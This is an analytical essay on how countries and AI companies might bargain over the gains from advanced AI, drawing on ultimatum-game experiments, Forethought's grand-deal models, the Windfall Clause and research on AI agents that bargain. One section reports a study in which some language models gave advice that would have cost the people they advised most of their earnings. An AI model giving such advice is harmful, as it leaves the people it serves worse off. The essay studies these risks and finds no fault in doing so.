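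AI companies and the countries that host them will probably think they have earned their position. These experiments suggest that they will therefore offer less than the usual 40%. The other side may accept the smaller offer if it agrees that they earned their position.

In "Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims" (2005), Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl had pairs of people take a quiz that gave the better performer a larger claim on a pot of money. The pot then turned out to be too small to pay both claims, so each pair had to negotiate a division. The claims still strongly affected the players' opening offers, how much they conceded, how long they negotiated and whether they agreed.

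In a companion paper published in 2006, Gächter and Riedl compared what outsiders thought was fair with the agreements that bargainers reached. Suppose two people claim 800 and 400 units, but only 1,000 are available. Outsiders preferred to cut both claims by the same percentage, which would give 667 and 333. Bargainers came closer to an equal split, capped at each person's claim, which would give 600 and 400. The person with the smaller claim did better in bargaining than outsiders thought fair.

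If A claims 900 of the 1,000 units because of its wealth and B claims 800 because of its population, the first rule gives A 529 units and the second gives each side 500. The two rules nearly agree here because both claims are so large. The larger danger is that governments will promise their citizens shares based on optimistic forecasts. If A and B have each told their people to expect 600 units, a 500–500 split will feel like a loss to both, even though A will have 56 times what it has today and B will have 500 times.

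### Would countries turn down unequal gains?

The Indian villagers who accepted low offers would have lost their own money by refusing, whereas a president who refuses an AI settlement mostly gives up other people's gains and may win votes for standing firm. Governments can also make counteroffers and resume talks a year later, so refusing is less final than in the laboratory. Both differences make refusal more attractive to a government than to a villager, even when the stakes are enormous.

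A simple game about money also leaves out the security risk discussed earlier. B might refuse 100 units for fear of what A could do with 900, even if B thought the split was fair.

In "The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining" (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues found that experienced negotiators were more likely to refuse low offers in the ultimatum game than students or the general public were. Their participants were 102 senior people from government and business who had worked in international diplomacy or policy strategy for an average of 21 years. The more experienced participants tended to demand more.

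People who refuse bad offers may have more successful careers in negotiation, or they may learn to refuse on the job. Either way, the study weakens the argument that professionals would take whatever gains were available. It doesn't show that they would refuse when their country's future was at stake, since the game involved nothing comparable.

Voters also care about how gains compare between countries. In "The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences" (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim asked a representative sample of Americans about trade policies, varying whether the United States and its trading partner would each gain or lose. Respondents chose policies that helped Americans most over policies with the largest total gains. Some, especially those who saw trade as a competition between countries, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that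 helped both.

These respondents were objecting to the other country's gains, so a fairer split would not satisfy them. Similar voters in A might reject a 500–500 division because it would end A's lead over B, even though it would make A far richer. A settlement can therefore fail in the country that gets more as well as in the country that gets less. However, the survey respondents had no money at stake, and people might choose differently if their own incomes were about to rise fiftyfold.

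How leaders describe a settlement could affect whether voters accept it. Under an even split between A and B, a leader could truthfully tell voters that they will be fifty times richer, which invites them to compare the deal with their lives today. If an opponent points out, also truthfully, that the rival country will be five hundred times richer, voters are invited to compare themselves with foreigners instead.

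### What if AI systems do the bargaining?

An AI system bargaining for a person has no income of its own to lose and may not feel insulted by a low offer, but it has learned from a lot of human writing about fairness. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models play the ultimatum game with imaginary sums from $10 to $10,000. The models either played for themselves or advised a person, and their opponent was either a person or another AI.

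| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B, distilled) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The models' average offers differ from each other far more than the average offers in most human experiments do. GPT-5 mini came close to what theory predicts for purely selfish players. Mistral and the smaller Llama offered more than half on average, often explaining that a generous offer was the safest way to avoid refusal. If every model always played its averages, 10 of the 36 pairings of proposer and responder would end in refusal. In five of those, GPT-5 mini makes the offer to another model.

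The averages hide large differences between situations. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the larger Llama offered about 92% of $10 when playing for itself against another AI, but about 20% when advising a person. Four of the six models offered smaller shares as the amount rose, while Gemma offered larger ones. As responders, three models lowered the minimum they would accept when the amount rose, as people do, but the larger Llama raised its minimum. No model could win or lose money, so the amount was only a number in the prompt.

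Some of the models' advice would have lost users money. When GPT-5 mini advised a person on what to offer another person, it recommended less than 4% on average, which most people would refuse. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that if human responders insisted on at least 25%, someone following this advice would lose about 92% of what they could have earned. When DeepSeek advised a person who faced an AI, it recommended offers below the minimum that DeepSeek itself accepted as a responder.

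These models are small or inexpensive, and none is among today's most capable. A company or government would also give its agent detailed instructions, whereas Araujo and Uhlig deliberately kept theirs simple. They note that other researchers have changed how models play by assigning them personalities such as "greedy" or "fair". The results are therefore a reason to test a bargaining agent before using it, but they are weak evidence of how the best available agent would behave.

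Delegation also changes the game, because someone can choose an agent's minimum in advance. Suppose B uses an agent that accepts anything above 0.2% and A finds out. A could offer 3 of the 1,000 units and keep 997. B's agent would accept, and B's people would have three times as much as today.

B could instead program its agent to refuse anything below 400 units and let A inspect the code. A's best reply would then be to offer 400. The threat is believable if the software can't change its minimum, whereas A would know that a human negotiator might give in at the last minute. But if A has meanwhile programmed its own agent never to offer more than 300, the two agents will fail to reach a deal that would have made both countries far richer.

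Agents could also hide the intentions that make people angry. B's people might resent a 900–100 split less if they thought an impartial system had produced it, just as people accept lower offers from a random device than from a person. But A's government would have written its agent's instructions, so B would have good reason to blame A for the result. If B's legislature had to ratify the deal, it could still reject what B's agent had accepted.

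## Can parties agree on shares before they know who will lead?

The students in the lawsuit experiment settled more often when they read the evidence before learning which side they were on. Governments already know which country they represent, but they don't yet know whose AI will be the most powerful. They may find it easier to agree on shares now than after one of them has won.

### The veil of ignorance

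One way to judge a society's rules is to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in that society. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a "veil of ignorance".

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls disagreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought people behind the veil of ignorance would have no basis for assigning probabilities and too much to lose from a bad result, so they would choose the arrangement best for the worst off.

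In the earlier example, A produces more when it can keep more. Under logarithmic utility, Harsanyi's reasoning narrowly favours letting A keep two thirds of the total. Rawls's rule favours letting A keep 40%, because B's people get the most at that share.

Real governments are behind a much thinner veil of ignorance. A knows that it is A and is unsure only whether it will win. If A and B have equal chances of winning, the natural compromise is to split a fixed 1,000 units evenly, with 500 each. Behind a full veil, people with logarithmic utility would instead divide the units equally per person, which gives A 200 and B 800. Countries with no chance of winning gain nothing from the uncertainty, and A and B could easily leave them out.

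### What is a guarantee worth?

In Forethought's example of two great powers, the winner of a race for AI gets 10,000 units and the loser falls to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, and they agree on the odds. If a power's chance of winning is *p*, it values the race as much as a guaranteed

10^(4*p*) units

At even odds this is 100 units, so a deal that guarantees both sides that much leaves a surplus of 9,800 to share. The surplus gets smaller as one side pulls ahead:

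| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Other side's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split gives each side 5,000 units, so both prefer it to the race if each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but the leader will insist on more than half.

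Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* claims that deals made under ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. In the model this is a matter of degree, since a leader with a 90% chance can already demand at least 40% of the total, while the other side would settle for almost nothing.

### Why might the leader wait?

If both sides use the same information well, neither can expect the odds to move in its favour, because today's estimate already includes any change they expect. News will still move the odds. The surplus falls faster when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even, so on average it shrinks.

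Suppose the leader has an 80% chance today, and next year that chance will be either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 today and will average 7,685 next year.

The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the leader gets 5,789 units by signing today. If it waits, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. The other side gets 4,211 units by signing today, and waiting is worth only 3,759 to it.

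Forethought points out that the weaker side can solve this by offering the leader a better deal now. In this example, it could offer 6,150 and keep 3,850, and both sides would prefer that to waiting.

However, the two sides lose less by waiting than the fall in the surplus suggests. If both are sure to sign next year, they will still have 10,000 units to divide, and they lose only some certainty about their shares. Their minimums for signing today add up to 9,850 units, so an early deal is worth only about 150 units to them, compared with the 724-unit fall in the surplus. The case for hurrying is much stronger if waiting might mean that they never sign.

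### What if both sides expect to win?

In the model, both sides agree on the odds of winning, but in reality each may trust its own engineers and discount the other's. Suppose each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. At least one must be wrong, but each will demand at least 1,585 units. Those minimums total only 3,170, which still leaves plenty of room for a deal.

Optimism does so little damage here because parties with logarithmic utility are strongly averse to losing. A party with square-root utility is more willing to gamble, since it needs four times the resources to get twice the utility.

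| Utility | Each side's minimum at even odds | Each side's minimum if both expect an 80% chance | An even split fails if both sides' confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 1,585 | 92% |
| Square-root | 2,550 | 6,432 | 70% |
| Linear | 5,000 | 8,000 | 50% |

In the last two rows, each side expects an 80% chance of leading, and together they demand more than 10,000 units, so no fixed split can satisfy both. With linear utility, the sides gain nothing from a deal even when they agree on the odds, unless the race itself causes losses.

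Optimism also matters more when losing is less severe. If the loser would keep 1,000 units and the winner 9,000, then even under logarithmic utility both sides would reject an even split once each is more than about 73% confident of winning.

Optimists could instead agree that the winner will give the loser a tenth of its gains. Each side thinks it will probably be the one paying, but it would lose little by paying and would be protected from ruin if the other side won. Under square-root utility, two sides that each expect an 80% chance of winning would value this deal at about 6,760 units, compared with 6,432 for the race, so both could sign it even though they disagree about who will win.

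### Insuring against a small total

Parties can also trade when they don't know how large the gains will be. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who will each have 100 units if AI greatly enlarges the economy and 10 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely. Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the economy grows that much, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it doesn't. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66 units, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value equally rises from 31.6 to 35.5.

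A poor country could buy similar protection from a richer one, which would promise help if growth disappointed. But private deals like Bob's may be hard to enforce, because courts in most common-law countries generally won't recognise a sale of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

### Would the winner keep its promise?

A deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold. Suppose a power has an even chance of leading, and would get 5,000 units if an even split held and 1 unit if its rival broke the deal. Under logarithmic utility, it should sign if it thinks the deal has at least a 54% chance of holding.

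By the same arithmetic, a power with a guaranteed 5,000 units would gain by breaking the deal once it was more than about 92% sure of winning everything. The parties therefore have to prevent either side from getting that far ahead, or ensure that even a side that far ahead would be worse off if it cheated.

Forethought considers several ways to do this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither superpower could attack without fearing retaliation, and AI powers could similarly leave themselves open to sabotage. They could hand the decision to retaliate to AI systems that would follow through even when retaliating no longer helped. They could build a joint force, run by AI, to enforce the terms. Or they could merge some of their functions until neither could manage alone, as European countries did with trade and currency policy.

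All of these enforcement systems require each side to check what the other has built. A breakthrough in AI may be easier to hide than a missile silo, and a system that one side says will hold it to the deal may do something else. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but I think this is the weakest part of the case for early deals. The systems would have to be ready before the race was decided, and nobody would have tested them by then.

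### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost money, but the decision was still sensible. Early deals will produce many losers of this kind. The more serious worry is that people will later realise their reasoning was bad even given what they knew at the time. A government might trade away resources because it couldn't imagine a use for them, or because it followed AI advice that its officials didn't understand. If human labour is worth little by then, the country's people may be unable to earn back what they lost.

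One safeguard is an expiry date. Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. It cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But the next deal will reflect whatever power each side has by then. If one side's chance of winning everything has risen to 99%, it can demand 91% of the total.

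Another safeguard is the 10% cap that Forethought suggests for sales of future resources. In the great-power model, a cap sacrifices surprisingly little. Suppose the odds are even and the winner gives the loser only a tenth:

| Agreement | Winner | Loser | Worth to each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Winner gives up 1% | 9,900 | 101 | 1,000 |
| Winner gives up 10% | 9,000 | 1,001 | 3,002 |
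| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Under logarithmic utility, the 10% deal provides 87% of the utility gain from an even split, and the 1% deal provides 59%. Smaller transfers are easier to enforce because the winner gains less by breaking the deal. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would reject the 10% deal but accept the 1% deal. These results depend heavily on the utility function. A loser with a tenth of the resources might also be unable to defend that share.

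The parties could also include a clause, as Forethought suggests, that voids the deal if an agreed future AI model judges that it was badly conceived, given what they could have known when they signed it. This would help with honest mistakes, but every loser would have a reason to claim that it made one. The side that wins the race may also have built the model that judges the deal.

### The Windfall Clause

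Companies can make early commitments too. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits to benefit humanity. The amount would depend on a company's yearly profits as a share of world output, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket:

| Profits as a share of world output | Portion donated |
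|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

With world output at its 2026 level of $123.6 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $124 billion of yearly profit. If it made $200 billion, it would owe about $760 million. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion. That company would owe $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. A company whose profits equalled half of world output would keep 56% of them.

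Such a promise has a low expected cost for a company that probably won't have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that if a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning those profits, the expected cost was about $650 million in present value. (At the 10% discount rate they give, it should be closer to $980 million.) They compare this with the $414 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They also argue that directors could legally approve the clause because courts judge such decisions by their expected cost at the time.

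The clause could also send money across borders without waiting for governments to agree on a tax. But a company could evade it with creative accounting, and a rival that hadn't signed would have more money to invest. Unlike a deal between great powers, the clause gives the company no insurance. The company gets only goodwill and perhaps less pressure for harsher taxes.

*Democratising AI* (2023) still described the clause as a proposal four years later, and no leading AI company is publicly known to have adopted it. OpenAI made a related commitment in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. By then large profits had become much easier to imagine, which made the cap more valuable to the public and more of an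 obstacle to raising money.

### Have the United States and China discussed shares?

The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that negotiators had held a first session on AI's "risks and benefits" and planned another by the end of November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

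The word "benefits" leaves room to discuss shares, but the accounts published up to late November describe talks about safety and mention no proposal to divide the gains. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out an agenda on 10 November that covered testing models before release, keeping humans in control and warning each other of serious incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

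In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries build their capabilities, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. This offer would not commit China or the United States to any division of future wealth.

Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States was ahead and China second, adding, "Whoever wins SI wins" ("SI," short for "super intelligence," is his term for AI). In Forethought's model, a winner-take-all race gives both sides a strong reason to share, but that reason is much weaker for a side that is confident of winning. If the United States put its chances of winning at 95%, it would refuse any share below 63% of the total.

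The United States is also trying to improve those chances. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Trump as saying American companies would not be allowed to build data centres overseas, and reports that he would let China buy only older chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told the paper that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. A government with that aim has little reason to offer an even split, though it might still agree to a small payment from the winner to the loser.

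## Can a dispute over shares turn a common gain into a conflict?

Suppose A and B both want a settlement and disagree only about the rule. A wants proportional shares (900–100) and B wants equal shares per person (200–800). Under either rule A gets at least 200 units and B at least 100, so the dispute is about the other 700.

### How large is the dispute?

Measured in units, A and B dispute 70% of the total. The dispute looks smaller under logarithmic utility. The table uses base-10 logarithms, so each tenfold increase in a party's resources adds 1 to that party's utility.

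| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over today under the rule it dislikes | 1.35 | 2.00 |
| Extra gain under the rule it prefers | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Each side gets about two thirds of its best possible gain even if it loses the dispute over shares. This supports Drexler's view that large gains make fighting over shares less attractive, at least when a fight puts the whole deal at risk. Suppose A can accept 200 units now, or hold out for 900 and risk going back to 9. A should hold out only if the risk of failure is below about 33%. For B, the limit is about 31%. If the total were a million units, the limits would fall to about 13% for A and 15% for B.

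Still, a party that will accept a 30% risk of losing everything is not very cautious. Under linear utility, the limits are 79% for A and 88% for B. Drexler acknowledges that under logarithmic utility, growth doesn't reduce the value of winning the argument. Abundance makes the deal more valuable, so it helps most when a quarrel would destroy the deal. But in many quarrels the parties spend part of the gains competing for the rest, or delay signing.

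### Spending the gains on a fight

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of competition for a prize. Each rival spends resources, for example on lobbyists or soldiers, and doesn't get them back whether it wins or loses. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

If A spends *a* and B spends *b* to win the disputed 700 units, A's average gain is

700*a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*

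A keeps spending until one more unit would add less than one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when 700*b* / (*a* + *b*)² = 1. B reasons the same way. If both have linear utility, each spends 175 units, a quarter of the prize. Together they spend half the prize, yet each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent a single unit.

On average A ends up with 375 units and B with 275, compared with 550 and 450 if they had halved the disputed units. If B loses, it gets only 100 units after spending 175, which leaves it 75 units worse off than today.

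If the rivals have logarithmic utility, A would spend about 109 units and B about 40, which reduces the waste from 350 units to 149. B spends less than A because losing would leave it with less, so A wins about 73% of the time. But a larger total doesn't reduce the wasted fraction. With a million units to divide, A and B would still waste about 15% of them.

*Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that the wasted fraction also doesn't depend on the size of the prize in Tullock's original model, where costs are proportional to effort. If costs rise with the square of effort, as in an example from the same paper, doubling the prize doubles the wasted fraction.

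People in experiments usually spend more than the theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 studies of Tullock contests and reports significant overspending in 28 of them, with a median of 72% above the prediction. Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, since more than 40% of participants in one experiment spent money on a contest with no prize. Overspending tends to be lower with two rivals. For two players, each with a budget equal to the value of the prize, Sheremeta's estimates imply overspending of about 22%. At that rate, A and B would waste 427 of the 700 disputed units.

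Some evidence suggests that richer rivals fight less. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) had groups of three students compete for 180 tokens. In theory, each student should have spent 40 tokens whatever their budget.

| Budget per round | Average spending |
|---|---|
| 90 | 46 |
| 180 | 70 |
| 540 | 46 |

Spending rose with the first increase in the budget and fell with the second. In another version, participants with 180 tokens also received a fixed payment that they couldn't use in the contest. They spent less than those who had only the 180 tokens, so being richer seems to have made winning matter less. The prize stayed at 180 tokens (worth £5.40) while the participants got richer, but in an AI settlement the prize would grow too. This experiment therefore can't show that general abundance would make rivals spend less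 on fighting each other.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

A and B could also lose much of the gain by waiting. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. They hold out until one gives in, and neither gets any gains in the meantime.

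Suppose the settlement would produce 1,000 units every year, and the parties discount the future at a yearly rate *r*. Outlasting the other side is worth 700/*r* units, which is 7,000 units at a discount rate of 10% and 70,000 at 1%. A patient party also loses less by waiting, because it values next year's gains almost as much as this year's, so parties that give more weight to the future have more reason to hold out.

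Fearon's formula for the average delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* and *y* are one state's yearly share under the deal it prefers and the deal it dislikes, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs to the two states of having no deal, apart from the missed gains. The table sets these costs to zero. Its last two rows adapt the formula to logarithmic utility.

| | Average delay at a 10% discount rate | Average delay at a 1% discount rate |
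|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, 1,000 units a year | 23 years | 233 years |
| Logarithmic utility, 1,000 units a year | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| Logarithmic utility, a million units a year | 0.8 years | 8 years |

Abundance does shorten the standoff under logarithmic utility, as Drexler would expect. But a settlement meant to last for centuries gives patient governments a strong reason to hold out for better terms. In the equilibrium behind these figures, neither side does better on average than if it had conceded on the first day, because each is always indifferent between conceding now and conceding later.

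These delays are not inevitable. The model has other equilibria in which one side concedes at once. It also allows only two deals, whereas real governments can propose compromises. Fearon acknowledges that when states can make any offer and know each other's position, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Delays can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a side can hold out to show that it can manage without one.

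Fearon offers some historical evidence. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not indefinitely match American military output, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. He wanted to continue a costly arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give in first. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, negotiators made the main concessions only when the American delegation's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Fearon treats these cases as a preliminary assessment, and other factors, such as the complexity of the issues, also delay negotiations.

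The model also implies that parties won't bargain seriously over shares if they think nobody could enforce the result. This may be one reason the United States and China have discussed AI safety but, as far as is publicly known, not how to divide the gains. If governments found better ways to verify an agreement, they could make a deal possible but also start a dispute over its terms.

### Do such quarrels end in war?

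In "Global Communications and National Power" (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that conflicts over global communications were mostly about which efficient outcome to choose, and that the states' relative power decided them. For example, two countries that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other, so both gain from dividing the radio spectrum, but they may still disagree about who gets which part.

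Until the 1970s, countries divided the radio spectrum with little conflict, because they mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone. New technologies then changed which countries had power, and some countries challenged the existing division, which led to new rules. When countries disagreed on basic principles and one side was much stronger, as with satellite images of other countries, the stronger states did as they pleased.

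AI could be another technology that gives countries a reason to reopen old divisions. Krasner's cases suggest that the weaker side would be more likely to end up with poor terms or no agreement than with a war. But a large lead in AI might let a country disarm its rivals, which controlling part of the radio spectrum doesn't.

### Can capable agents still fail to agree?

If A and B delegate the talks to AI agents, the agents may sincerely follow different principles. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this "normative disagreement". In one of their games, two players each choose option B or option S:

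| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

A player who wants the largest total chooses B, and one who wants to help whoever gets least chooses S. If the two players follow different principles, both get nothing. Choosing between B and S with a coin toss that both can see would give them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the largest Nash product. A reasonable principle therefore supports each of the three options.

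Stastny and colleagues trained simple AI agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse when they followed the same principle and much worse when they followed different ones. In one game, some agents mistook the other's principle for cheating and punished it.

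The researchers then built agents that could follow several principles and would switch when they noticed their partner following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no principle in common. For example, if A's agent accepts either proportional shares or a 550–450 compromise, and B's accepts either equal shares per person or the same compromise, the two agents could settle on the compromise.

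But the other side can exploit flexibility. If B's agent accepts any of the three rules and A's accepts only proportional shares, A gets 900 units. Each government therefore has a reason to make its agent less flexible than the other side's, and if both do so, there may be no rule that both agents accept. The experiments used small agents that knew each other's payoffs, so they show how a deal can fail but not how often today's systems would fail to reach one.

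Better AI could make commitments more dangerous as well as more useful. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes agents that can make verifiable commitments. Before the talks, each agent can limit what it will later accept and can make its demands depend on the other agent's commitments.

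Suppose A's agent commits to accepting no less than 900 units because it expects B to give in once B learns of this. B's agent might anticipate this and refuse to receive messages until it has committed to accepting no less than 800. When they compare commitments, their demands total 1,700 units and neither can back down. Both agents may have reasoned well from what they knew. More intelligence would help only if it let them predict each other's commitments or find a safer kind of commitment in time.

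DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, which makes failures like this possible. The model is a starting point for research and includes no experiments and no estimate of how likely failure is. It also leaves out bluffing about private information, reputation, and the choices of the people who train the agents.

### Changing what the parties argue about

A and B could bargain over the division rule instead of the shares. As with the climate formulas, this helps little when there are only two parties. It helps more if the rule will apply to many future technologies and neither side knows which rule will favour it. But the longer a rule will last, the more each side gains by holding out for one it prefers, so bargaining over a permanent rule could make Fearon's problem worse.

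The parties could also average the rival rules, which gives A 550 units and B 450, the same as the even blend of wealth and population discussed earlier. Under logarithmic utility, both sides prefer this to tossing a coin between the two rules, because it avoids the risk of getting the worse one. A coin toss is still useful for things the parties can't divide, such as the right to appoint the head of a joint institution.

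Averaging encourages the parties to propose extreme rules. If A replaced proportional shares with a rule that gave A 999 units, the average would give A 599.5. B could respond by adding a second rule that gave B 800, and the average of all three would give B about 534. The parties would have to agree on which rules count before averaging them, which might be almost as hard as agreeing on the shares.

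An arbitrator could choose the division for A and B. If the arbitrator tends to split the difference, both sides have a reason to exaggerate. In final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for some salary disputes, the arbitrator must pick one side's proposal without changing it. Suppose B proposes 400 units for A, and the arbitrator thinks A should get 550. If A asks for 900, the arbitrator will choose B's proposal because it is closer to 550. If A asks for 650, the arbitrator will choose A's. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate, although it is weaker if they don't know what the arbitrator thinks is fair.

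Arbitration works in baseball because the players and teams can't easily ignore the result. A government that could produce most of the units alone might refuse an arbitrator, or reject the decision afterwards. Arbitration is most useful when neither side can do well without a deal and both want a way to give in without appearing weak.

### Should the parties divide some of the gains now?

An interim division would let people benefit while the talks continue. It would also lower the stakes, because favorable terms are worth less in a five-year deal than in a permanent one. In Fearon's model, the parties agree sooner when the deal will not last as long.

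But an interim deal can prolong negotiations over the permanent one. Suppose A and B can divide 100 of the 1,000 yearly units while they negotiate, with 55 going to A and 45 to B. Under logarithmic utility and a 10% discount rate, the average delay before a permanent deal rises from 2.3 years to about 8, because each side loses less by waiting.

Handing out everything that isn't in dispute would be worse. A would get 200 units a year and B 100, which is what each would get by conceding. Neither would have a reason to concede, and the other 700 units a year could go unused indefinitely. An interim deal should therefore set an end date for the payments, or a default rule that takes effect if the talks fail. The parties would have to bargain over the default, but they could do so before they had invested so much in their positions.

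### Can they make failure less costly?

A safe Pareto improvement changes what happens when bargaining goes badly, without changing how the parties bargain. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for people who delegate decisions to agents. Both sides change their agents' instructions so that, whatever happens, each side does at least as well as it would have under the old instructions.

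Suppose A's and B's agents have an 80% chance of agreeing on a 550–450 split. Otherwise they lock in incompatible demands and go to war, which leaves A with 3 units and B with 0.2. The two governments can instead tell their agents to bargain exactly as before, but to stand down if their demands clash.

| | Agents agree (80%) | Demands clash (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 550 and 450 | 3 and 0.2 |
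| New instructions | 550 and 450 | 9 and 1 |

Neither side can lose from this change as long as the agents bargain as before. That condition is hard to meet, because each agent has less reason to compromise once failure no longer means war. Under logarithmic utility, both sides would be worse off than with the original instructions if the chance of a clash rose from 20% to more than about 25%.

One proposed solution is to give an agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care about preventing a harmless loss as much as it cares about preventing the real damage. A could train its agent to treat the loss of a worthless statue as seriously as the loss of A's power plants. B's agent could then threaten the statue and get the same concessions as before. If the talks failed, B would destroy the statue and leave the power plants alone. This works only if B can verify that A's agent has the new goal,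 and if B doesn't prefer to threaten the power plants.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to make. Instead of standing down after a clash, they could hold a lottery in which the winner's preferred rule applies. This would avoid the war and let them use all 1,000 units. But A would want the odds to match its chance of winning a war, and B might want even odds, so they would again be arguing over a fair division, this time of the chances of winning the lottery.

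DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements among the most promising ways to reduce conflict between AI systems. They could be valuable even if they only prevented wars. But if A's and B's agents stood down after every clash, the two countries would still have only 10 units between them, and they couldn't get the other 990 until they agreed on how to share them.
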